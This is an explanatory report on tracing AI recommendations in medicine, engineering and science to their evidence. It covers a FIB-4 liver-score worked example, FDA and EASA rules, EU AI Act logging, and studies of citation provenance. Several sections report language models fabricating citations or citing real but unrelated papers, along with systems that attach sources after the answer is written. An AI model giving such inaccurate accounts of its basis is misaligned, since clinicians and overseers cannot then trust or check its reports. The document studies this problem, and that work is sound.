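# Tracing AI Recommendations to Evidence in Medicine, Engineering and Science

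## What it means to trace an AI recommendation to its evidence

A recommendation has evidence traceability when a reader can follow each claim behind it back to the source, data or calculation that supports it. Doctors, engineers and scientists expected this of one another long before they used artificial intelligence (AI). Clinical guidelines cite trials, structural engineers file calculations with their drawings, and scientific papers include references and sometimes data and code. AI systems now give advice in all three fields, often in confident prose, and people who act on it need a reason to rely on it. One reason is that a competent person can check the output by tracing its claims to their evidence. Another is tool qualification, which is proof that a tool is reliable enough for people to use its outputs without checking each one. Tool qualification also depends on tracing, because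 testing a tool requires correct answers that someone has traced to their evidence.

### Recommendations, claims, sources and evidence

A recommendation is advice to do or accept something, such as ordering a second liver test, using a deeper beam or concluding that a drug slows tumour growth in mice. It usually rests on several claims, which are single statements that someone can check separately. The advice to order a liver test may rest on one claim about the patient's blood, one about a formula and one about a threshold in a guideline. A source is the document, dataset, measurement or calculation that a claim leads to. Evidence is the part of the source that gives a reason to believe the claim. An eighty-page guideline is a source, but perhaps only two of its sentences are evidence for a particular claim, so a reader given a link to the whole document still has most of the checking to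 do.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, linked medical claims to evidence at the sentence level. They built 1,536 test questions for medical AI, and physicians broke the expected answers into 6,411 criteria that a grader can judge one at a time. Each criterion that contains a medical claim is linked to an evidence record, which includes details such as the issuing organisation, year, version, target population and threshold. The record is linked to the exact span of source text.

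What counts as evidence differs by field. In medicine it is mostly research on groups of patients, from randomised trials down to expert opinion, and the guidelines that panels base on that research. The patient's own measurements are also evidence, because a guideline can't be applied to a patient without them.

Engineers work from requirements, codes and calculations. A requirement states what a structure or device must do, such as carry a given load. A code is a published set of design rules, often with legal force, that sets safety margins and acceptable methods. Engineers use calculations to get from these to a dimension. For a beam resting on two supports under a uniform load w over a span L, the largest bending moment is wL²/8, so 10 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres gives 45 kilonewton-metres, and the engineer picks a section whose resistance under the code exceeds that. Anyone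 can redo this arithmetic, but doing so does not test the 10 kilonewtons per metre, which came from a requirement or a code and needs its own link to that source.

In research, the evidence for a finding is the data, the code that turned the data into a result, and the literature supporting whatever the researchers took as established. Another scientist can check whether the result follows from the data by rerunning the code on the same data. This does not test whether the data are sound or whether the cited papers contain what the argument needs from them.

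### Why fluent text arrives without its source

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. This process spreads facts across many parameters and blends them from many documents, without recording their sources. Suppose a model writes that a certain liver score of 1.3 or more calls for a second test. Its training text may have included that threshold in a current guideline, a superseded edition, a lecture handout and a forum post, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which of them influenced it.

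Asking the model for a reference does not solve the problem, because the model can generate the reference as it generates other text, as a probable sequence of names, title words and digits. The result is often a real paper, but it is sometimes a fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist, which looks the same on the page as a real one.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question. The model then generates an answer from the combined text. The system can log which passages it retrieved and in which version, so the reader can look them up. But the log records only which passages were available, and the answer may draw on them, on the model's training, or on both. Some systems generate the answer first and then look for a document that resembles it.

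Zhao and colleagues found a gap between AI systems' medical knowledge and their ability to give its basis. Ten systems each correctly answered between 311 and 318 of 319 multiple-choice questions on guideline content. When the same systems interpreted real laboratory reports, they earned on average 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, 37% for applying the right rule to the patient, and only 17% for a step that required them to state the rule and name a source for it. The last score was low partly because the prompts didn't ask for sources and the expected sources were mostly Chinese guidelines, so a response could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. Even so, a clinician would need a separate search to verify a correct conclusion given without a source.

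### Five questions to ask of a link

When a recommendation comes with links, a checker can ask five questions about each one. Does the source exist? Does it support the claim? Does it apply to this case? How strong is it? Did it shape the answer? If the source does not exist, the other four questions do not apply. Otherwise, a good answer to one question gives little assurance about the others.

Checking that a cited document exists is the easiest step, and a program can do most of it by looking up the title or identifier. The checker should also confirm that the document is the cited version and has not been withdrawn.

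A source supports a claim if it states or implies that claim, and checking this means reading the passage. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, covers 11 early evaluations of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. The limitations it lists include interpretive errors despite accurate citations, where OpenEvidence misinterpreted a real paper.

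Applicability concerns whether evidence that supports a claim in general also holds for the patient, structure or dataset at hand. Zhao and colleagues did not treat citing a guideline as proof that it applied. Their reviewers compared each case with the source on population and age range, symptoms and other illnesses, type of specimen, laboratory method, unit, reference interval, threshold, country and document version. A support program sorted each criterion into verified, insufficient evidence or applicability mismatch, and physicians reviewed its findings. Even experts find applicability hard to judge. When three physicians graded model answers, they agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. Individual physicians' scores on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for that question, compared with 0.64 to 0.81 for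 whether the answer had matched the case to the right evidence.

Strength is how reliable the evidence is. Guideline panels commonly print a grade beside each recommendation. In the American Diabetes Association's scale, as Guideline Central reproduces it, B stands for well-conducted cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, and E stands for expert consensus or clinical experience. A prestigious guideline can therefore contain advice based on opinion, which is why Zhao and colleagues stored the type of source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields.

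OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that it now grades the evidence behind every answer using GRADE, a rating framework used by the World Health Organization and most major guideline bodies. The company argues that a medical answer's trustworthiness depends on the strength of the underlying evidence, and that when the answers themselves are reviewed instead, physicians have to take the result on faith. The company is right about visibility, since physicians can see a grade but not a reviewer's work. However, the grade doesn't show whether the answer interprets the evidence correctly. An answer that misstates a large, well-run trial or applies it to the wrong patient still carries the trial's high grade.

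The remaining question is attribution faithfulness, which is whether the cited source shaped the model's answer or the system attached it afterwards. A source can exist, support the claim, fit the patient and be strong without having influenced the answer. The reader of that one answer loses nothing, because the claim is still well supported, but a problem arises when the sources are updated. A hospital that replaces an old guideline in its document collection expects the answers to change, and they will not if they came from the model's training.

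### A worked example: advice on a liver test

A 60-year-old has a blood test. Aspartate aminotransferase (AST) is 50 units per litre and alanine aminotransferase (ALT) is 40; both are enzymes that leak from injured liver cells. The platelet count is 200 × 10⁹ per litre. An AI system computes the fibrosis-4 index (FIB-4), a score for the risk of liver scarring, and advises a second test. Alenezi (2026), in *From Evidence to Implementation*, gives the formula, and the calculation runs:

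FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (60 × 50) / (200 × √40) = 3,000 / 1,264.9 ≈ 2.37

The advice has two branches, and a checker has to follow both.

Of the four numbers taken from the patient's data, age traces to the date of birth and the other three each trace to a laboratory report. The checker confirms that each report belongs to this patient, that the units match the formula and that the arithmetic is right. If the system had swapped the two enzymes, the score would be 1.70, which still leads to a second test. The advice would be right, but the score behind it would not match the patient's records, and the same error could make the advice wrong for another patient. The sample date also matters, because acute illness and temporary enzyme changes distort the score. If a repeat test a month later gave an AST of 20 and an ALT of 25, with the same platelets, FIB-4 would fall to 1.2.

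The other branch of the trace covers the threshold, which comes from *AGA updates MASLD care pathway* (Brunk, 2026). The article reports the March 2026 revision of the American Gastroenterological Association's advice on metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD), the common condition formerly known as non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. Patients who score below 1.3, or below 2 from the age of 65, can stay in primary care and repeat the test every one to two years. Those at or above the threshold should have a second test, so a 60-year-old who scores 2.37 needs one. The second test is usually elastography, which measures the stiffness of the liver, and patients with a stiffness of 8 kilopascals or more should see a specialist. Where elastography is unavailable, a blood test called the enhanced liver fibrosis test can be used instead, with a cutoff of 9.2. Because Brunk's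 article is a news report, a strict checker would also read the pathway in the journal *Gastroenterology*, in case the summary left out a condition.

A screening sheet from the American Diabetes Association (2025) leads to the same advice for this patient, whose score is 2.37, but it also has clinicians refer patients who score above 2.67 to a specialist. At 2.8, the sheet would lead to a specialist, whereas the pathway, as Brunk describes it, would lead to a second test. Readers can't see that difference if a system writes "guidelines recommend" without naming one. Age alone can make the difference matter, because the same blood results in a 68-year-old give a score of 2.69.

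The sources exist and support the advice, but whether they apply depends on facts that the four numbers do not contain. The gastroenterologists' pathway is for people with type 2 diabetes, people with overweight or obesity and another metabolic risk factor, and people with fat in the liver on a scan or raised liver enzymes. Whether an AST of 50 counts as raised depends on the laboratory's reference range. Alenezi recounts that researchers derived the score in 2006 from patients with both HIV and hepatitis C and later validated it in other liver diseases. It is inaccurate in people under 35 and, as the title of *Diabetes and obesity reduce FIB-4 accuracy in MASLD referral pathways* indicates, less accurate in some of the people clinicians are meant to screen. Alenezi notes that recent consensus allows clinicians to start with elastography or the enhanced blood test instead for patients with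 complicated type 2 diabetes.

The steps that support a single piece of advice can differ in strength. The diabetes association gives a B to its advice on a second test, but that advice is for adults with diabetes or prediabetes, so the grade does not automatically apply to a patient with neither. The *Austrian multisociety consensus on metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* gives a grade of B1 to the use of such scores to estimate the probability of scarring and C1 to its list of whom to examine.

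The test's accuracy limits what the AI system may claim. In *Limitations of Guideline‐Recommended Risk Stratification in Identifying MASLD Patients*, a study of 458 patients with biopsies, FIB-4 had a false-positive rate of 43% and a false-negative rate of 26% for significant scarring. Patients who have had a biopsy probably differ from those in an ordinary practice, but these error rates are too high to treat a FIB-4 score of 2.37 as a diagnosis. The evidence supports arranging a second test, but a system that cited the same guideline for "this patient has advanced fibrosis" would be making a claim the guideline does not support.

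Brunk reports that a score below the threshold excludes advanced scarring with a negative predictive value of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten low scorers are free of it. In *Comparing FIB-4, VCTE, pSWE, 2D-SWE, and MRE Thresholds and Diagnostic Accuracies*, a meta-analysis of more than 50,000 patients, the 1.3 cutoff detected only 71–74% of those with significant or advanced scarring. These findings can both be true because, where few patients have the disease, most low scorers are free of it even if the test misses more than a quarter of those who have it. A lower cutoff of 0.75 would detect nearly 90% of advanced cases. An AI answer that reassures a patient by citing only the negative predictive value has a real source, but it omits the share of cases the test misses, which a worried patient would most want to know.

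A tester can check whether the guideline passage shaped the answer by changing the threshold in the retrieved copy from 1.3 to 2.5 and asking again. If the system still cites the passage and still advises a second test for a score of 2.37, the advice came from somewhere else.

### Reasons for tracing

The most obvious reason to trace a recommendation is to find errors, as the example shows. A physician who sees only the conclusion can agree or disagree with it, but needs the chain to find the swapped enzymes, because the conclusion happened to be right. The chain also helps the physician weigh the advice. A patient who would have to travel a day for elastography may reasonably ask how good the score is, and the answer is in the accuracy studies, further back in the chain.

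Advice also has to change when its evidence does. The March 2026 pathway replaced the 2021 version. Between the two, regulators approved drugs for moderate scarring, which makes missing it more harmful. An organisation that has recorded which version of each source it used can list every answer or rule that depends on a revised passage and review only those. Zhao and colleagues designed their records for this use but have not yet tried it across successive editions of a guideline.

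Finally, tracing lets people hold someone accountable. A provenance record stores the inputs, sources, versions and steps that produced an output. With it, people can tell whether an error came from a wrong laboratory value, an outdated guideline, a misreading by the model or a clinician's decision to go ahead regardless. Different people are responsible for each of these, and some legal requirements depend on whether a professional could review the basis for the advice.

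### How much advice is at stake

Clinicians already put a large number of questions to AI. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes an October 2026 study in *JAMA* that covered 271 million queries to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The queries came from 952,008 American clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Over that period, monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average active user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5. Multiplying the final figures gives about 28 million queries in June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of queries were about clinical decisions, prominently treatment and management.

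Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, and the company supplied the data but did not fund the work. A French-language blog post, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that the JAMA Network itself licenses content to the platform. The study counted queries and did not measure whether the answers were correct or what happened to patients, so these ties matter less than they would if it had judged the platform's quality.

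Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries lay outside anaesthesiology. A surgeon who asks about a liver score has less background knowledge for spotting a wrong threshold. The surgeon therefore depends more on the linked passage and is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily. Checking the passage takes time. If each answer took five minutes to check, an assumed figure, checking would have taken the average user about three and a quarter hours in June 2026.

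## Deciding whether each output must be checkable or the tool must be proven

Checking each output adds work to every use, and it is possible only if the output comes with evidence that a competent person can review. The alternative, tool qualification, requires most of the work before the first use, and it covers only the task, inputs and software version that the developer tested. Medical and aviation regulators both include this choice in their rules, but they differ on when each approach applies.

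### The FDA's four criteria for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and it can require a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers which products the agency means to oversee. To be exempt, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

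1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendations: it supports or advises a health care professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
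4. Review: it enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The input and information criteria divide data by type. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. A program that gave the liver advice described earlier would use a patient's age and three laboratory results, so it would probably meet both criteria. If it also analysed raw ultrasound data from the follow-up test, it would be a device.

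### What a clinician needs for independent review

For the review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended user and the patient population. It should list the inputs, explain how to obtain them and specify the data quality required. It should also describe in plain language the algorithm's general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients. With each recommendation, the clinician should see the relevant patient facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

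The sources also need to be identifiable and available, for example a guideline with its date or version. The FDA adds that clinicians understand a recommendation better when they can see how the logic applied to the patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient's data matched. Developers should put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. They still need to describe the basis of an algorithm's advice if the algorithm is proprietary. They may choose another approach, as long as clinicians can still review that basis.

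Two examples in the guidance show that access to the underlying studies can affect whether a program meets the review criterion. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Both disclose their inputs, and neither decision is urgent. The cancer program meets the criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out which ones best match the patient. The depression program fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

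A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and reports its overall performance, but it still fails because clinicians cannot adequately review an individual recommendation. The program does not adequately show which items it takes from the patient's record or which variables drove the recommendation, and clinicians cannot see whether the development and validation data were independent.

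A clinician may be able to review an answer and never do so. The FDA's exemption depends on what the software is intended to enable and does not require a record of actual checks. A hospital that relies on clinicians' review as a safeguard has to find out separately whether they review the answers.

### How urgency, images and weak sources change the result

The FDA pairs several programs with close variants that it would regulate. Each program in the left-hand column gives a single recommendation or prediction, and the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for those that meet the other criteria.

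| Program left alone | Variant regulated as a device | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| The same cardiovascular program | Adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation | Quality of the source |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
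| Drafts a report summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself | Image input |
| The same report program | Uses information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources | Quality of the source |

The FDA regulates urgent uses because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary from the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency supports the claim about bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. This objection weakens that claim more than the rule, because a clinician without time to read the evidence can't review it, even if urgency doesn't increase bias.

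The guidance has no general definition of "time-critical". Cooley gives 24 hours as an example of the limit, but the FDA's examples do not support a fixed cutoff. One program the FDA lists as exempt interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, a decision doctors would normally make the same day. A developer has to consider how long a careful review would take and whether the clinical situation allows it.

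The law excludes software that analyses images from the exemption, so such software is a device even when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a nodule that software has marked on a scan and judge the mark directly, which may be easier than checking a risk score built from thousands of records.

### What changed from the 2022 version

The FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options, even where only one was medically appropriate. The agency has kept its reading of the law but now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when software offers a single option because only one is appropriate. Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA does not say how developers should decide when that is the case. Cooley notes that the agency also now accepts some programs that produce risk scores, such as the cardiovascular example.

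In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the recommendation criterion. On 6 January 2026 it moved urgency to the review criterion, and on 29 January it removed a leftover reference from the recommendation criterion. The practical result is largely unchanged, because software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. The agency also broadened what counts as medical information about a patient and put more weight on usability.

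The guidance mentions AI techniques as one possible basis for a recommendation, but Covington observes that the FDA does not explain how a medical chatbot could meet the criteria. Doing so would be quite difficult because clinicians may ask a chatbot about almost any condition, using whatever facts they choose to type, whereas the developer of a program that ranks cancer drugs can describe its inputs and validation data.

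### The aviation regulator's principle for tools

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

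The words "fully" and "independently" set a demanding standard. Suppose an AI tool proposes inspection intervals for an aircraft part. An engineer can verify the output by recalculating every interval from the original fatigue data, but not by reading the tool's explanation and finding it reasonable. Checking a tenth of the intervals would leave the other nine-tenths dependent on the tool. The FDA's exemption requires software to make review possible, whereas EASA's principle counts verification only when it actually takes place.

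EASA also sorts AI by how it works with the human user. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision. Level 1 systems assist people, including with decisions. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels do not measure harm, and even a Level 1 system can contribute to an accident if it gives a pilot wrong advice and the pilot follows it.

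EASA published its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They give detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal to carry this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA also took comments until 12 August 2026 on a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3.

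Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why proving a machine-learning system is hard. Engineers test conventional aviation software partly by confirming that their tests exercise every part of the code. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers have to document the data, test the model on independent datasets and quantify how well its performance should carry over to new inputs. Before it published the proposal, EASA intended to start by excluding machine learning from the two most safety-critical classes of component.

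Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, chose to start with this low-risk function, in which the pilot always decides, so that they could work out what evidence to require for a neural network. The company and the regulator agreed on a way to show compliance based on the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results. The case combines both routes, since the company tested the tool and the pilot could still reject its advice.

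### Setting the amount of proof by the risk of the decision

The FDA takes a graded approach to AI that produces evidence about drugs. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, sets out seven steps. A company defines a question, describes the model's role in answering it and assesses the model's risk. It then plans how to establish that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The draft covers evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not the use of AI to discover drugs.

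Model risk combines the model's influence, meaning how much its output contributes compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model is used to identify trial participants who can go home after a dose without being monitored in hospital. Its output alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another, a model is used to check how full drug vials are, but the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in samples before releasing a batch, which lowers the model's influence.

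If the evidence falls short, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or abandon that use. The framework thus lets a company do less to prove the tool when it checks the outputs more, and vice versa. This also suits research and engineering, where people often check part of an output and rely on the tool for the rest.

### Logging and transparency under the EU AI Act

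The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI. This category includes listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety-related AI in regulated products. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. *Article 13* requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The Act separately requires human oversight.

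These duties support both routes but don't guarantee that an output can be traced to evidence. The provider must state the tested accuracy of every high-risk system, but must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". A log could record the time, input and model version without identifying the guideline passage behind a recommendation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that logs of system events miss failures in how people delegate work to AI and oversee it.

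Neither duty applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed both. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the law to 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group if they need an outside body's assessment.

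Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act works differently for aviation, relying on aviation law to incorporate its requirements, which is the purpose of EASA's proposal. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A laboratory using such a system has to rely on the standards of its own field.

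The EU and the FDA also treat recommendations differently. In the EU, some AI in the listed uses falls outside the high-risk class if it only prepares information for a human decision. Mondaq reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, referring a person to relevant data can qualify, but giving a specific recommendation would not. In the United States, specific advice to a clinician can remain outside device regulation if the clinician can review its basis.

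### Is accuracy enough without an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not sacrifice accuracy to get explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled account of its mechanism, because they have evidence that these drugs work. Convincing theories about disease, on the other hand, have led doctors to give useless or harmful treatments. But London also argued that people should use a machine-learning system only for the specific tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate and reliable.

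*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticises explanations that software generates after a model has produced its answer. A common kind is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. If the map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still can't tell whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to the feature they would have looked for. The paper therefore recommends thorough validation in varied populations and treats explanations mainly as an aid for developers and auditors.

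Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts much of this criticism but reaches a different conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that developers should build models simple enough for people to understand. With well-structured data, she finds, these models are often as accurate as more complex ones, or nearly so. The liver score is one such model, since anyone can see how its four inputs produce the result. Her argument is weaker for images and free text, where pixels and words mean little alone and large neural networks have been hard to match.

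A stronger reply is that good test results can conceal a dangerous error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes such a case. Researchers had trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The models learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, and sending them home could have killed them. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers found the mistake because they could read the rules in one of the models.

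London's condition deals with part of this problem. Predicting who dies under normal hospital care is a different task from predicting who would be safe at home, and nobody had validated the models for the second. But someone has to notice the difference before designing the right test, and they are more likely to notice it if they can read the model. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Every tablet in a batch of aspirin has the same composition, while a model's errors can concentrate in one type of patient and change after a software update.

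Much of the dispute concerns how a model computes its answer rather than whether evidence supports the answer. A clinician can check a treatment recommendation against a trial without knowing anything about the model's parameters. The criticism of heat maps does not apply to that kind of check, although a citation, like a heat map, can create unwarranted confidence.

The case for relying on a tool's tested accuracy is strongest when the task is fixed, correct answers are available and the test cases resemble those in use. Software that detects strokes on brain scans can meet these conditions, and an emergency leaves little time for reading explanations. A service that answers any medical question has no single error rate that applies to every question, so clinicians have more reason to want the evidence behind each answer. Evidence also matters more for new scientific claims, because testers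 have no known correct answers to compare them with.

It is hard to rule out very rare errors by testing. If a tool makes no mistakes in n independent and representative tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its error rate p is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a beam-sizing tool errs less than once in 10,000 designs would therefore take about 30,000 error-free tests, while an engineer can check the strength of one simple beam in minutes.

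### A procedure for choosing

An organisation can settle the question for each use of a tool by working through four points.

1. Time available. Estimate how long a proper check takes and compare it with the time before someone must act. If the check does not fit, do not count human review as a safeguard.
2. Ease of checking. Decide whether a competent person, or a separate program, can verify the whole output from its sources. Where they can verify only part of it, the rest depends on the tool.
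3. Quality of validation. For whatever nobody will verify, look for tests of the same task and software version on similar cases. A high score on a different task does not count.
4. Harm from error. Set the highest acceptable error rate according to the worst likely result, and require both checking and validation where one mistake could kill someone.

If a tool is wrong in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, then e × (1 − c) of its outputs are still wrong after review, assuming the reviewers add no errors. For example, if the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 75% of those errors, 0.5% of outputs remain wrong. A tool with a well-tested error rate of 0.3% would do better without review, provided its errors are no more harmful.

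For the liver advice, a clinician usually has days and can redo the arithmetic and read the guideline passage in minutes, so checking each output makes sense. A sepsis alarm leaves no time for that, so the hospital needs proof that the alarm works on patients like its own. If there isn't time to check the output and nobody has validated the tool, the organisation should not use it for that decision.

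## Building medical answers that carry their evidence

Whether a clinician can check an answer depends largely on when its sources entered the process. A model can produce references from memory, read passages before it writes, write from a database of facts with a source number for each, or write first and have another program find sources afterwards.

### Four ways to attach evidence to an answer

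When a model cites from memory, it receives the question and an instruction to cite, and generates the answer and its references in one step. This is quick and needs no document collection, but the references are not guaranteed to exist or to support the answer, because the system never consults a document.

To set up retrieval, developers split documents into passages and use a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input. If every passage has an identifier, a program can delete any citation that does not match a retrieved passage, which rules out fabricated citations. The model can still misread a passage, and the search can miss the best study. *OpenEvidence Clinical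 Question-Answering Platform* reports that the service avoided fabricated citations but that its answers depended on what it had retrieved.

A fact graph requires more work in advance. Developers extract single facts from documents and store each as two items joined by a relationship. For example, "loss of walking" joins "Duchenne muscular dystrophy" to "age 9 to 13". Each fact keeps the identifier of its source. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the relevant facts and the model writes from them. A reader can follow a citation to one fact and one paper. However, the graph contains only what the developers chose to extract, and an extraction error can affect every answer that uses the fact.

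To attach sources after writing, a program splits the finished answer into claims, searches for a document that supports each one and adds the link. A careful version then runs a verifier, such as the Med-V1 model, and removes unsupported claims. This method can work with any model. However, the model did not use these sources to write the answer, and a search for papers that support a claim tends to miss papers that disagree with it.

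| Design | What it can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Citing from memory | Nothing | The reader has to look up every reference |
| Retrieving, then writing | Each cited document exists and was in the model's input | A maintained collection and a search per question |
| Writing from a fact graph | The same, down to a single stored fact | Extraction and curation for each disease |
| Attaching sources afterwards | Each cited document exists and, with a good verifier, probably supports the claim | A search and a check for every claim |

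### What models cite from memory

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues tested every design in the table except attaching sources afterwards. They wrote 36 scenarios about three pairs of rare diseases that doctors easily confuse: myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome; Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy; and chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP) and Guillain-Barré syndrome. Fifteen scenarios are about diagnosis, twelve about the course of the disease and nine about treatment. A neuromuscular specialist refined 22 of the 36.

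The team first checked whether models could cite PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, which assigns every record a number called a PMID. When not asked for citations, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 gave no PMIDs, and GPT-4.1 gave two, both for papers in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead gave 89 references by author and year. One of them, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matches more than 600 PubMed records.

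The team then told three models to cite a PMID for every clinical claim.

| Model | PMIDs given | Relevant field | Unrelated field | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

Most of the wrong PMIDs belong to real papers because PubMed assigns the numbers roughly in sequence, so a plausible eight-digit number usually matches something. A program that checked only whether the cited document exists would have passed 94% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations. Even 15.3% is a generous estimate of how many citations support their claims, because the team counted a paper as relevant if its record contained a keyword such as "myasthenia", and such a paper may say nothing about the claim.

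Ahmed and colleagues conclude that better prompts and bigger models will not close the gap. That is plausible for models working from memory, but the models tested had no search tool, so the figures don't apply to products that look up papers. The team cites DeepRare, a diagnostic system that searches as it works, whose references physicians rated 95.4% accurate on average. However, DeepRare sometimes gave web addresses that do not exist, and asking the same question again can return different sources, which makes an old answer hard to audit.

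### A graph of facts against plain passages

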